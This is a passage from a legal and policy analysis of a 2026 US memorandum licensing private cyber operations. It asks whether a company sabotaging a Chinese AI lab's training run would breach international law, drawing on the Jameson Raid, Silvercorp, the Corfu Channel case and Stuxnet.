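A legitimate target is any foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against the US government, US persons or US interests. The definition leaves out groups that belong to a foreign government or are "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume that a group has no such connection unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

The memorandum doesn't define cyber-enabled crime, and it doesn't require a charge or conviction. Baker McKenzie lists economic espionage as a common example. American agencies and companies accuse Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to copy American models, which China's government disputes. If American officials decided that this was fraud or theft of trade secrets, a lab could fit the first half of the definition. That decision could be contested, because American courts have been reluctant to treat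 merely breaching a website's terms as a computer crime, though the false identities would make the case stronger.

The second half of the definition would exclude very few labs. It would still cover a lab whose copying Beijing merely knew about, and a private lab with state investors and a few government contracts. A lab would be safer if US intelligence agencies had clear proof that the Chinese government directed everything it did.

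In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Shah and Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write that the memorandum expressly forbids operations against state-associated groups. The exclusion is much narrower than that, because it covers only groups wholly under a state's direction, and a group can have close ties to a state without meeting that test.

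An American AI lab could also help start an operation against a competitor without joining the programme. Participating companies may sign commercial agreements with other firms and use threat information from them to propose operations. The lab could therefore give its evidence of copying to a participating company, which would have to disclose the agreement to the government. The lab's commercial interest in the result would not disqualify the proposal.

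The text therefore permits officials to treat a Chinese lab as a target if they conclude that it commits cyber-enabled crime. They could then approve corrupting its data, provided that this was unlikely to injure anyone or amount to force and that it complied with America's international obligations. Nobody is publicly known to have proposed this. Neither the memorandum nor the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), mentions AI labs. The fact sheet is about ransomware, scams and sexual extortion. The US government has so far preferred to respond to copying by advising developers and threatening sanctions.

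Sabotaging a well-known Chinese company would also be a strange choice politically. The programme's procedures must account for other American interests, and it must coordinate operations with the State Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Any of them could object that the sabotage would endanger the trade truce and the new dialogue on AI.

A later administration could weigh these reasons for restraint differently. Ivezic expects the programme's scope to grow, because theft of intellectual property is close to the crimes it already covers and participating companies would earn more if it covered more crimes.

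### How Washington treats China's contractors

The United States has long objected when China uses private companies in a similar way. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, and two officers of China's police ministry. They alleged that i-Soon had worked for at least 43 offices of the police and security ministries, and had charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Its alleged victims included American critics of the Chinese government and the foreign ministries of several Asian countries. i-Soon allegedly hacked some victims on orders and chose others itself, looking for a buyer afterwards.

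The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the ten defendants. On the same day, the Treasury froze any American assets of Zhou Shuai, a data broker charged in a separate hacking case, and of his Shanghai company. The United States combined criminal charges, a reward and financial sanctions. China could take similar measures against an American company under Chinese law.

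Prosecutors did not accept the Chinese government's involvement as an excuse. They also charged two of the officials who had allegedly directed the work, both police officers. If China followed this example after an approved American operation, it could charge the company's engineers and the two programme directors who had signed the approval. As officials, the directors would have a better claim to immunity than the engineers, but so would the Chinese police officers, who were charged anyway.

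The American programme is supposed to pursue criminals, while i-Soon allegedly spied on dissidents and diplomats. The United States also requires written approval for each operation and does not let its contractors sell what they find to the highest bidder. But these differences are little help to a defendant in a foreign court, because the crime in both cases is entering a computer without permission. Ivezic thinks the legal distinction still holds but is now much harder to explain in public, so American indictments will embarrass China less.

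He also points out that i-Soon could itself be a target. It worked for itself part of the time, so the Chinese government did not wholly direct it. An operation against i-Soon's servers might destroy the work of Chinese ministries along with the company's private business, and Beijing would probably treat it as an attack on the state. *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar problem in Russia, where criminal hackers are hard to distinguish from the government.

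### Supporters and critics

The White House says American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Existing methods have not solved the problem. Even Ivezic accepts that some governments ignore American requests for legal assistance for years, and that others warn the suspects. Police and companies can seize a gang's servers, but the gang often rebuilds within weeks.

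Shah and Harding welcome the programme with reservations. They think companies can help fight ransomware groups and scammers faster and on a larger scale, and would begin with a limited pilot, such as one to seize criminals' cryptocurrency. They also want Congress to give participants blanket legal protection for the first year. A Lawfare commentary also concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks, but objects that the programme need only report once a year to two White House officials.

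Many critics worry about retaliation. Companies have told policymakers that they fear for their staff, particularly if the programme targets Mexican drug cartels, according to Shah and Harding. They want the FBI to prepare plans for protecting employees. The law firm Steptoe warns in *Private Sector Hackers* that operations against criminals could provoke hostile states that work with them.

Ivezic thinks a foreign state would find the company easier to punish than the government behind it. The state could seize the company's local assets, charge its local staff or revoke its licences. It might also hack the company in return. The company could not end the dispute by itself, because it has no standing to negotiate with a foreign ministry and the memorandum provides no channel for it to do so.

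Ivezic adds that American companies outside the programme could also lose foreign customers. Security software has deep access to a customer's computers, and some foreign buyers may switch to other suppliers because they cannot reliably tell whether an American vendor is a participant. Ivezic admits that this argument favours his own consulting firm, which advises European and Middle Eastern clients on reducing their dependence on foreign technology. The worry is still plausible for AI companies, whose foreign customers give them large amounts of confidential data.

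### China's response

Two days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *US cyberattack push risks fueling ‘privateer-style’ cyber piracy, disrupts global cyberspace order* (2026). In it, Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy accused Washington of using cybercrime as a pretext for licensing private attackers. He said that American companies had secretly helped intelligence agencies with such attacks for years, and predicted that more of them would pose as non-state actors while sabotaging other countries.

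The memorandum is evidence against that last point, since it openly describes participants as working for the government. But if Chinese officials share Xiao's suspicion, they will be slow to believe that any American company acted alone.

Beijing had already expressed a similar suspicion about AI companies. In early March, a reporter asked about news that the Pentagon was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies to search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for weaknesses. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the US government asks major technology companies to serve its geopolitical and military aims, and promised that China would protect its cybersecurity with "all measures necessary" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

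The reported talks were separate from the August programme, which targets criminal groups and would not cover a foreign government's networks. If an AI company searched Chinese networks under a Pentagon contract, any intrusion the contract called for would be an act of the United States. The company's engineers could also face espionage charges in China. Other AI companies might come under suspicion even if they had refused to take part.

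### No protection from foreign courts

The memorandum does not protect participants from foreign prosecution, and a president could do little to protect them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the national laws that implement an EU directive on computer attacks make unauthorised access a crime, with no exception for intrusions approved by American officials. The memorandum also does not commit the government to paying a company's legal costs or covering its losses. The departments could add that commitment to their contracts, but it would not free an engineer imprisoned abroad.

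The risk extends beyond hostile countries. Criminals often work through hijacked computers that belong to innocent people, so an operation against a Russian gang could damage a server in the Netherlands. Dutch prosecutors could then open a case against the American staff, and an arrest warrant from a Dutch court would be valid throughout the EU. The US government could reduce this risk by asking the Dutch authorities for permission first, but that would make the operation slower and harder to keep secret.

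The president has publicly declared that participants act on the government's behalf. They would therefore have a better claim to functional immunity than the engineers in the scenario, whose government kept their orders secret, but the United States would still have to assert that immunity for them. Ivezic expects companies to keep lists of countries that their operators should not visit. Some of those countries may be American allies.

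## The Jameson Raid: a company attacks a neighbouring state

Victorian Britain gave the British South Africa Company far more freedom than companies have under the American programme of 2026, which requires officials to approve each private operation in writing. In December 1895 the company sent its police to invade the Transvaal, an independent republic run by the Boers, who were mostly descendants of Dutch settlers. The British government disowned the raid almost at once and never accepted liability for it, but many Boers did not believe that ministers were innocent, and the two countries were at war less than four years later.

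### Rhodes's company and its police

The mining magnate Cecil Rhodes founded the company, which received a royal charter in 1889. It had shareholders and directors like any other business, but the charter also let it govern territory, make laws and keep a police force. It ruled the land north of the Transvaal that became Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Rhodes was also prime minister of the Cape Colony, a British possession to the south.

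Prospectors had found enormous gold deposits in the Transvaal in the 1880s. The gold attracted tens of thousands of foreigners, mostly British, who soon outnumbered the Boer men. President Paul Kruger's government taxed the mines heavily and made the newcomers wait years for the vote. Rhodes had large mining interests there and wanted to bring the Transvaal into a federation under British control. He later told the journalist W. T. Stead that he had feared the foreigners would otherwise overthrow Kruger themselves and set up a republic hostile to Britain.

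The plan was for the foreigners in Johannesburg to revolt and seize the government's arsenal in Pretoria. A company force under Leander Starr Jameson, one of Rhodes's administrators, would then ride in to "restore order". The conspirators gave Jameson an undated letter, written in advance, that begged for help to protect women and children.

But the Johannesburg leaders could not agree on what should replace Kruger's government, and they told Jameson to wait. He crossed the border anyway on 29 December with 500 to 600 men, at least eight machine guns and some light artillery. His men were supposed to cut the telegraph line to Pretoria but cut a fence by mistake, so the Boers tracked them from the start. Jameson surrendered on 2 January 1896, before he reached Johannesburg. The raiders had lost about 18 men and the Boers four.

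### What ministers in London knew

Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, knew that an uprising was likely and that Rhodes wanted a force on the border to support it. That autumn his ministry had given the company a strip of land, officially to protect a new railway, and Jameson set out from there.

Chamberlain probably did not expect Jameson to invade without an uprising. When he heard this might happen, he said a successful raid would ruin him and hurried to London to stop it. He had the British high commissioner at the Cape repudiate Jameson, and warned Rhodes that the company could lose its charter. A messenger caught up with Jameson and ordered him back, but Jameson ignored the order.

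The raid falls somewhere between the tolerated and lone versions of the AI scenario, because Chamberlain tolerated a different plan from the one the company carried out. Historians still disagree about how much he knew. Jean van der Poel concluded in a 1951 book on the raid that he was deeply implicated. Others think he knew about the planned uprising but not about the raid.

A House of Commons inquiry condemned Rhodes in 1897 and cleared Chamberlain. The inquiry convinced few of the government's critics. Chamberlain himself sat on the committee, which did not make Rhodes's side hand over several telegrams that might have shown what the Colonial Office knew.

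### Who paid for the raid

Kruger handed the raiders over to Britain. In July 1896 a London court convicted Jameson and five of his officers under the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870, which forbids preparing a military expedition against a friendly state without the Crown's licence. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. Jameson got 15 months, his second-in-command got ten, and the others got between five and seven. London society treated Jameson as a hero. The government released him that December because he was ill, and in 1904 he became prime minister of the Cape Colony.

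The plotters in Johannesburg received harsher sentences, although they had barely fought. A Transvaal court sentenced four leaders to death for high treason, including Rhodes's brother Frank. Kruger's government commuted the sentences and then released the four for £25,000 each. Most of the other plotters paid £2,000 each.

Rhodes resigned as prime minister and from the company's board, but rejoined the board two years later. The company kept its charter and governed Southern Rhodesia until 1923, but lost control of its armed police and the strip of land on the border to the British government. The raid had left Rhodesia with few defenders, and when the Ndebele people rose against company rule in March 1896, they killed hundreds of settlers within weeks.

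The Transvaal sent Britain a bill for £677,938 in costs and another £1 million for "moral and intellectual" damage. Britain treated the bill as mainly the company's responsibility. Some accounts say the company paid almost £1 million, but Kruger was still pressing for an indemnity when he met British negotiators in 1899.

### Disavowal and distrust

Britain disowned the raid and so avoided adopting it; adoption would have made the company's act Britain's own. Britain also punished the raiders, though lightly. These steps were enough to spare the British treasury from paying the claim for damages, at least for a while.

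The same defence would be weaker today, because under modern rules a state is responsible for private bodies that exercise governmental authority, even when they exceed their instructions. The company governed its territory under a royal charter, and its police were the territory's public force. Britain could reply that invading a neighbour was not police work, but that would be hard to argue. An ordinary AI company has no such powers, so a prompt American disavowal of the sabotage would protect the United States much better.

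A US denial of involvement might not persuade China. The Boers had good reasons to doubt Britain's denial, including the border strip, the missing telegrams and Jameson's short stay in prison. To be more convincing, the US government would have to prosecute the engineers seriously and let outsiders see its communications with the company. Intelligence agencies would probably resist that disclosure.

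Other governments can also make a disavowal less effective. On 3 January 1896 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, sent Kruger a telegram congratulating him on defeating the raiders without help from "friendly powers". This implied that Germany might have helped if asked. The British public was furious with Germany, which made Jameson more popular and a harsh sentence for him harder to demand.

After the raid, the Transvaal bought large quantities of modern weapons and formed a military alliance with the Orange Free State, the other Boer republic. Jan Smuts, a Boer general who later led South Africa, called the raid the real declaration of the war that began in October 1899, but most historians give it a smaller part. Thomas Pakenham puts much of the blame on Alfred Milner, the high commissioner Britain sent to the Cape in 1897, who pressed Kruger over voting rights until negotiations failed.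 Iain Smith also stresses Britain's desire for political supremacy in the region. J. A. Hobson, writing during the war, blamed the mine owners. The raid could still have contributed under any of these explanations, since Kruger might have conceded more to a government he trusted.

### Silvercorp in Venezuela, 2020

A much smaller private raid led to a formal accusation of aggression. On 3 and 4 May 2020, about 60 Venezuelan dissidents and two former American special forces soldiers tried to land in Venezuela in two boats from Colombia. They planned to seize an airfield and remove President Nicolás Maduro. The Americans worked for Silvercorp, a Florida security company run by Jordan Goudreau, another former special forces soldier. In October 2019, Silvercorp signed a contract with representatives of Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader whom the United States recognised as president. Guaidó's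 side said it later broke off contact.

Venezuelan agents had infiltrated the group, and the Associated Press (AP) had described Goudreau's efforts two days before the landing. According to a later AP report carried by CTV News, he had sought money from the Trump administration, the opposition and wealthy Americans, mostly without success. Venezuelan forces killed at least six of the raiders and captured most of the rest.

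Security Council Report's *Venezuela* (2020) explains that Venezuela complained to the UN Security Council on 13 May and that the Council met a week later at Russia's request. The United Nations' *Real Negotiation among Venezuela’s Main Political Actors ‘Only Way Forward’* records the discussion. Venezuela accused the United States and Colombia of organising, training and financing the raiders, and cited the UN's 1974 definition of aggression. Russia called the raid "an act of aggression". The American representative said the United States "has not entered Venezuela" and denied any involvement. Britain's James Roscoe, in *Moving Venezuela toward a democratic future* (2020), blamed "a rogue group of mercenaries in speedboats". The Dominican Republic wanted an independent investigation before anyone drew conclusions.

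The United States blocked a statement that Russia had drafted for the UN Security Council (AFP's *U.S. Blocks Russia's UN Text on Mercenaries in Venezuela* (2020)). The Council never decided who was responsible. If China took the sabotage of an AI lab to the Council, the United States could likewise block any statement or resolution.

A Venezuelan court sentenced the two Americans to 20 years in prison. They came home in a 2023 prisoner exchange for an ally of Maduro whom the United States was holding on money laundering charges. American prosecutors charged Goudreau in 2024. MCAC's *US arrests a former Green Beret over the failed 2020 raid* describes 14 counts, mostly concerning weapons he allegedly sent to Colombia without an export licence. He pleaded not guilty, then disappeared before his trial. Cohen, a Reuters reporter, says prosecutors asked a judge in March 2026 to declare his $2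 million bail forfeited.

In January 2026 the US military itself captured Maduro. AFP's *US trial of Venezuela’s Maduro set for June 2027* (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to drug trafficking and firearms charges. Governments that already doubted the American denial of involvement in the 2020 raid will find it even harder to accept now, although the capture does not show that Washington was behind that raid. They may remember this if an American company damages a foreign lab.

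### Laws against private expeditions

American prosecutors can also charge people for the expedition itself. The Neutrality Act, which dates from 1794, makes it a crime to start, finance or join a "military or naval expedition or enterprise" from the United States against a country with which it is at peace. The maximum sentence is three years.

In May 2026, a Miami jury applied it to four men involved in the assassination of Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse. Two of them owned a Florida security company that had recruited about 20 former Colombian soldiers. The U.S. Department of Justice lists "expedition against a friendly nation" among the convictions. The men could receive life sentences on the more serious charges, including conspiracy to kill or kidnap.

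The plotters in the assassination of Haiti's president had let others believe they worked for the US government, and on the night of the killing one of them shouted that American drug agents and soldiers were carrying out the operation (Charles and Weaver, in *Federal jury convicts four South Florida men in assassination of Haiti's president*). Another plotter was an FBI informant, and one of his handlers had attended a meeting with the defendants. Prosecutors insisted that the government had not endorsed the plot and that the FBI did not know about it. An AI company's staff could make similar claims about official support, for instance to reassure nervous colleagues, and Chinese investigators who found those messages might well believe them.

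The Neutrality Act probably does not cover the sabotage of a training run. The Supreme Court's best-known decision on it, from 1896, concerned armed men who sailed for Cuba, whereas engineers typing commands in California are unarmed and stay in the country. A prosecutor could argue that the act's term "enterprise" is broader than "expedition", but no court is publicly known to have applied the act to a cyber operation. The argument would be stronger if hackers disabled a country's air defences to help an armed coup.

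A related statute, section 956 of the federal criminal code, covers conspiracies to damage property abroad that belongs to a foreign government or falls into a listed group such as public utilities. This would exclude most commercial labs. A state-owned computing centre might qualify if a court accepted that corrupting data damages property. Prosecutors would have little reason to test either law, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already makes the sabotage a crime.

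### The host state's own duty

States have paid heavily for failing to stop private attacks. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, which raided Union merchant ships for the Confederacy. American diplomats had warned Britain about the ship, but Britain acted too late to detain it. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships. Britain had passed the Foreign Enlistment Act, under which Jameson was later imprisoned, partly in response to that dispute.

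The modern duty of due diligence rests mainly on the *Corfu Channel* case, the same one in which Britain swept for mines without Albania's permission. In 1946 two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949. Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had not warned the ships. The judges said a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

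A government's control of a territory does not prove that it knows everything that happens there. But the judges recognised that victims have trouble collecting evidence inside another country, so they allowed them to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. China would benefit from this approach, since most of the evidence of what American officials knew would be in Washington.

The second edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2017, adapts the duty to cyber operations. A state breaches it if all of these conditions are met:

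- Someone conducts a cyber operation from or through the state's territory, or through infrastructure its government controls.
- The operation affects a right of another state, and would be unlawful if the first state had conducted it.
- It has serious adverse consequences for the other state.
- The first state knows about the operation or should know.
- It fails to take the measures that are feasible in the circumstances.

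The second condition addresses a legal gap. *Beyond State-Centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016) points out that a private cyber operation, however destructive, cannot violate sovereignty because only states can do so. The manual therefore treats the operation as if the state had carried it out.

A government "should know" about an operation if it would have found out in the normal course of events. Norway says this is more likely when the attackers use well-known malware that is easy to detect. What a state can feasibly do depends on its money and technical skill. A government that makes a reasonable effort does not breach the duty just because the attack succeeds. The manual does not require states to monitor all their networks or prevent every attack.

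### Who accepts the duty in cyberspace

CCDCOE's *Due diligence* treats the duty as binding and collects the statements of governments, which are divided:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Accept a binding duty | Australia, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Do not accept that a binding duty exists yet | Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
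| Undecided or asking for more clarity | Canada, Singapore |

The African Union also accepts the duty in a common position. Israel objects that the duty developed largely in environmental law, where governments usually control or supervise the dangerous activity, while most of cyberspace is in private hands. New Zealand says that if a binding duty did exist, it should apply only when a government actually knows about the attack.

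The United States accepts only that a state must take reasonable steps once notified. China's wording is broader than the Tallinn Manual's rule because it covers harm to another state's interests even if the harm is not serious and violates no right.

### Officials who knew about the sabotage

In the tolerated version of the scenario, American officials know that the company plans to corrupt the Chinese lab's training run and do nothing. Their knowledge would meet even New Zealand's strict standard. The US government could still argue that nobody had notified it, because the victim had not yet noticed the attack, but this would be a strange defence when its officials knew more than the victim did.

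They would also find it hard to claim that they could not have acted. A call from the Justice Department might have stopped the company. Officials could also have threatened prosecution or warned the Chinese government. The new US–China channel for AI incidents would have made a warning easier to send. Austria thinks a state must at least inform the victim, while Italy says states should share information but have no general obligation to do so.

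The timing matters more, because the two sources differ on when the duty to act begins. The Tallinn Manual mainly covers attacks that are under way or about to begin, while Ireland says a state must take reasonable preventive measures once it knows of an identifiable risk. If officials learned of the plan months before the attack, Ireland's rule would clearly require them to act then. Under the Manual's narrower rule, the duty might arise only when the company was ready to start. But the sabotage continued unnoticed for some time, so officials who stayed silent throughout would breach either rule.

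Washington's best argument might be that the harm was not serious enough. Nobody got hurt, and one company lost $300 million in an economy worth many trillions. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic accept that serious harm need not be physical, although the Czech examples involve critical infrastructure and hospitals. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer 2024) describes economic harm as an emerging category of significant cyber harm. China would have a stronger claim if the lost run mattered to its wider economy or to public services.

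If the United States had breached the duty, it would be responsible for failing to act, not for the sabotage itself, but it could owe just as much. The International Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947 for the damage to the ships and the deaths and injuries, even though Britain had not shown that Albania laid the mines. In the Bosnian genocide case, by contrast, the court awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, because nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted them. If a telephone call from Washington would have stopped the American company, the case would be much closer to Albania's. Even then, China might not get its money soon. Albania refused to pay, and the two governments settled only in the 1990s, for about $2 million.

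Other countries may also owe China a duty. If the company ran its attack through rented servers in the Netherlands, China could ask the Dutch government to shut them down, and in the Dutch government's own view, it would have to take reasonable action. Colombia was in a similar position in 2020. The raiders had trained on its territory, and one of their leaders had reportedly asked its intelligence service for support in 2019. Colombia denied involvement, but a claim that it had failed to stop the raiders would have been easier to support than a charge of aggression.

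The case would be harder if the company told officials only that it intended to look around inside the lab's network, and its engineers then corrupted the training run. Like Chamberlain, the officials could say that they had never agreed to what happened. But most states that accept due diligence also apply it to what a government should have known, and China could argue that officials who let a company break into a rival's network should have expected it to do damage.

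## Stuxnet: when sabotage counts as force or armed attack

Jameson's men clearly used force when they rode into the Transvaal with machine guns, but sabotage by computer is harder to classify. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that apparently broke about a thousand machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A panel of experts on cyber law agreed that this was a use of force but split over whether it was an armed attack, which would have allowed Iran to respond with force. The AI scenario differs from Stuxnet in that nothing is physically broken.

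### What happened at Natanz

The machines were centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast to enrich uranium for reactors or, at much higher levels, for bombs. The plant had about 9,000. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal wear would explain, and thought Stuxnet could have been the cause. Warrick (2011) reported in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* that UN inspectors' cameras had recorded workers hauling away crate after crate of broken equipment.

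Estimates of the delay vary. US officials reportedly believed that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by a year and a half to two years, but other analysts consider that estimate too high. According to Iran Times, Albright's institute concluded in February 2011 that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. The loss of centrifuges may still have mattered, because Iran perhaps had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 of this type in total.

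The United States and Israel are suspected of creating Stuxnet. In 2012 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the two had built it together. Neither government has officially admitted this.

Iran played down the damage. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said in 2010 that Iran's enemies had succeeded in "creating problems for a limited number of our centrifuges". *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, finds even this admission out of character for a government so secretive about its nuclear work. Iran is not known to have claimed a right to use force in response, and such a claim would have drawn attention to its losses.

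Iran's later responses were less restrained. Many analysts regard the attacks that disrupted US banks' websites, over which American prosecutors charged seven Iranians in 2016, as retaliation for Stuxnet. In April 2021, an explosion and blackout hit Natanz again. Early reports said the plant was unharmed, but Iranian officials later acknowledged damage to centrifuges, according to The Intercept (2021). Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60 percent, closer to weapons grade than ever. Israel and the United States bombed the site in June 2025.

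### The ladder of breaches

A state that sabotages something in another country may commit up to four breaches, each harder to prove than the one before:

- *Violation of sovereignty.* The state interferes with people, activities or infrastructure on another state's territory.
- *Prohibited intervention.* The state coerces another in a matter that the other may decide freely.
- *Use of force.* The operation's scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as force.
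- *Armed attack.* The operation is among the gravest uses of force, again judged by scale and effects.

On the prevailing view, only an armed attack lets the injured state respond with force.

In the first Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, the experts could agree only that a cyber operation violates sovereignty if it causes damage. Schmitt and Watts would also count as a violation any loss of function that requires repair, such as replacing parts or reinstalling software or essential data. They would include altering or destroying data after unauthorised access as well.

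Hacking a company is usually not intervention. In Schmitt and Watts's view, the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, for example, neither coerced the US government nor concerned a matter reserved to it. But a state that attacked companies to force their government into a political decision would be intervening.

"Scale and effects" comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The judges said that sending armed bands into another country could be an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would have been more than a "mere frontier incident" because of its scale and effects. Scale is the amount of harm, and effects are the kind of harm. The Tallinn experts also applied the phrase to the lower threshold of force, and Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found no state that objected. Schmitt edited the Tallinn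 Manual, so he is not a neutral judge of its reception, but the article quotes many governments that use the same test.

The comparison with ordinary weapons works well if hackers make two trains collide. It is much less useful if they only wipe data. For such cases the experts listed factors that states would probably consider, including:

- how severe, immediate and direct the consequences are
- how far the operation intrudes into the target's systems
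- whether the operation has a military character, and how closely a state is involved
- what kind of target it hits

Severity is the only factor that can settle the matter by itself. Governments choose different factors from the list and sometimes add their own, so two governments could apply the same test to the same operation and reach different answers.

A state can also use force without carrying out the attack itself, as the United States did by arming and training the contras. Schmitt and Watts infer that giving hackers cyber weapons and the training to use them would also be a use of force, if the hackers' operations amount to force. Money alone would not be enough. A government that equipped an AI company to wreck a foreign data centre might therefore be using force even if the attack remained a private act.

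### How the experts classified Stuxnet

The Tallinn experts unanimously considered Stuxnet a use of force because it had destroyed machinery, but only some thought it grave enough to be an armed attack. Those who did could point to the physical damage at one of Iran's most important sites. The others could answer that nobody had been hurt and that the plant had kept enriching uranium.

The United States treats the thresholds for a use of force and an armed attack as the same. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that has publicly taken this position on cyber operations. Under the US view, if Stuxnet was an unlawful use of force, Iran had a right to respond with necessary and proportionate force.

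Only states make international law, though experts can interpret it, and states have said very little about Stuxnet. Corn and Jensen note in their Lieber Institute post that no state has called it a use of force. Both the victim and the suspected attackers had reasons to stay quiet. The Tallinn group's unanimous opinion is therefore persuasive, but no state practice supports it.

### Economic loss and loss of function

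Governments agree that a cyber operation can be a use of force if it kills people or causes extensive physical damage. They are divided over operations that cost a great deal of money or stop systems working without breaking them. Schmitt and Pakkam's survey allows a rough grouping:

| Position | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Economic damage alone can amount to an armed attack | France |
| Widespread economic damage may amount to force | Norway |
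| Very serious economic damage might amount to force | Denmark, Netherlands |
| Damage can include loss of function | Australia, Canada, Estonia, France, Germany, Iran, Ireland, Italy, Singapore, Switzerland |
| The test compares the harm with that of conventional weapons or violence | African Union, Costa Rica, United States |

The groups overlap, because a government can judge an operation by comparing it with a bombing and still accept that a lasting power cut meets that standard. No state in the survey had ruled out that economic damage could be an armed attack, but most had avoided the question.

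The states that accept that economic damage or loss of function can qualify give examples much larger than one company's loss. Norway cites sabotage of a country's financial and banking system, Singapore cites a long outage of its critical infrastructure, and France cites an attack that could paralyse whole swathes of the country's activity. France also says that a loss of function may not qualify if it is limited or reversible.

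They have good reason to be cautious. In 1945, the drafters of the UN Charter rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban on force to economic measures, and states have generally not treated sanctions as force since. Schmitt and Pakkam warn that if a cyber operation counts as force because of its economic effects, it is hard to explain why sanctions with the same effects do not. China would face this problem as well as the United States, since both impose sanctions.

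### The spoiled training run

In the directed version of the scenario, the size of the loss probably makes the sabotage a violation of sovereignty. It is less likely to count as intervention, because it slowed the lab down but came with no demand on the Chinese government. The case for intervention would be stronger if Washington had threatened to ruin more training runs until Beijing changed its AI policy.

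The sabotage almost certainly does not count as force. The $300 million loss equals less than ten minutes of China's economic output, which is far from the kind of national crisis that Norway and France describe. The chips worked throughout and the lab could start again. These facts weaken the argument China might make, that losing the use of the chips for six weeks was a loss of function and therefore damage. The harm was serious for the lab but reversible, and it did not interrupt any service the public relies on.

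China might have a stronger case if it counted several attacks together. France, Singapore and NATO accept that a series of smaller operations can amount to an armed attack if the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried them out. A year of sabotage against every leading Chinese lab would be much harder to dismiss than one failed run. Even then, the combined harm would have to be comparable to that of a conventional attack.

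### Broken chips, a fire and a military system

Suppose the operation had also destroyed a thousand AI chips, about as many machines as Iran lost at Natanz. Schmitt and Watts think any state cyber operation that physically damages private computers abroad is clearly a use of force. The United States refers to "significant destruction", so it might dispute a case involving only a few machines. A thousand advanced chips might cost $40 million, so the law could treat destroying them as force but not wasting $300 million of computing. This distinction is hard to defend as a measure of harm, but physical damage is easier to verify than the value of an unfinished model.

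If the sabotage started a fire that killed 20 people, it would be a use of force on almost any view and quite possibly an armed attack. The United States would say it was both. Other governments would ask whether 20 deaths are grave enough for an armed attack, and the law sets no minimum number. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence.

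Australia considers the consequences that an attacker intended or could reasonably have expected, including indirect ones, even if the saboteurs say they meant only to spoil some data. If the operation interfered with cooling or electrical safety, a fire would be easy to foresee. If it only changed numbers in a file, the attacker could more plausibly argue that the deaths were unforeseeable.

States also consider, among other factors, whether the target is military, so sabotaging a military AI system changes the analysis. Defence is plainly a matter for each state to decide, so the sabotage is more likely to count as intervention if it was coercive. But spoiling a military model that is still in training does not in itself hurt anyone or leave the country undefended. If the same operation disabled a working air defence system for weeks, China could reasonably call it force, and an armed attack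 if missiles followed.

Iran's armed forces published their own test in 2020, ten years after Stuxnet became public. It covers material damage that is, or is likely to be, widespread and grave, and it expressly protects public and private vital infrastructure, including defence infrastructure. The test could therefore cover a private company's data centre if the military depended on it. It might not cover Stuxnet, because the loss of a ninth of one plant's centrifuges is not obviously widespread.

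### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging China's AI

Corn and Jensen argue that carefully designed sabotage of China's AI development might break no rule. They place the idea in a long tradition of sabotage outside war. In 1916, for example, while the United States was still neutral, German agents blew up a depot in New York harbour that held munitions for the Allies.

Corn and Jensen argue that international law has no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as it has none against espionage. This is a better argument than their appeal to the long history of peacetime sabotage. That history does not show that sabotage is lawful, because states have also long spied on each other and still prosecute spies.

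They also think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development could be a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, so Washington could not sabotage it in self-defence. The research is not usually a prohibited intervention either, so countermeasures are generally unavailable too. Any American sabotage would therefore have to be lawful in itself, because the United States could not excuse it as a response to an unlawful act by China.

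In their view, whether the data is public or private has little bearing on coercion, but it may affect whether the operation touches a matter reserved to the state. An attack on a commercial lab's data would be easier to defend than one on data that Chinese ministries use to run public services. The operation's purpose matters more, but governments rarely announce it when the sabotage is covert. If an American official boasted that the operation would force China to abandon its AI strategy, the statement could turn a debatable case into intervention.

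### Self-defence against a company

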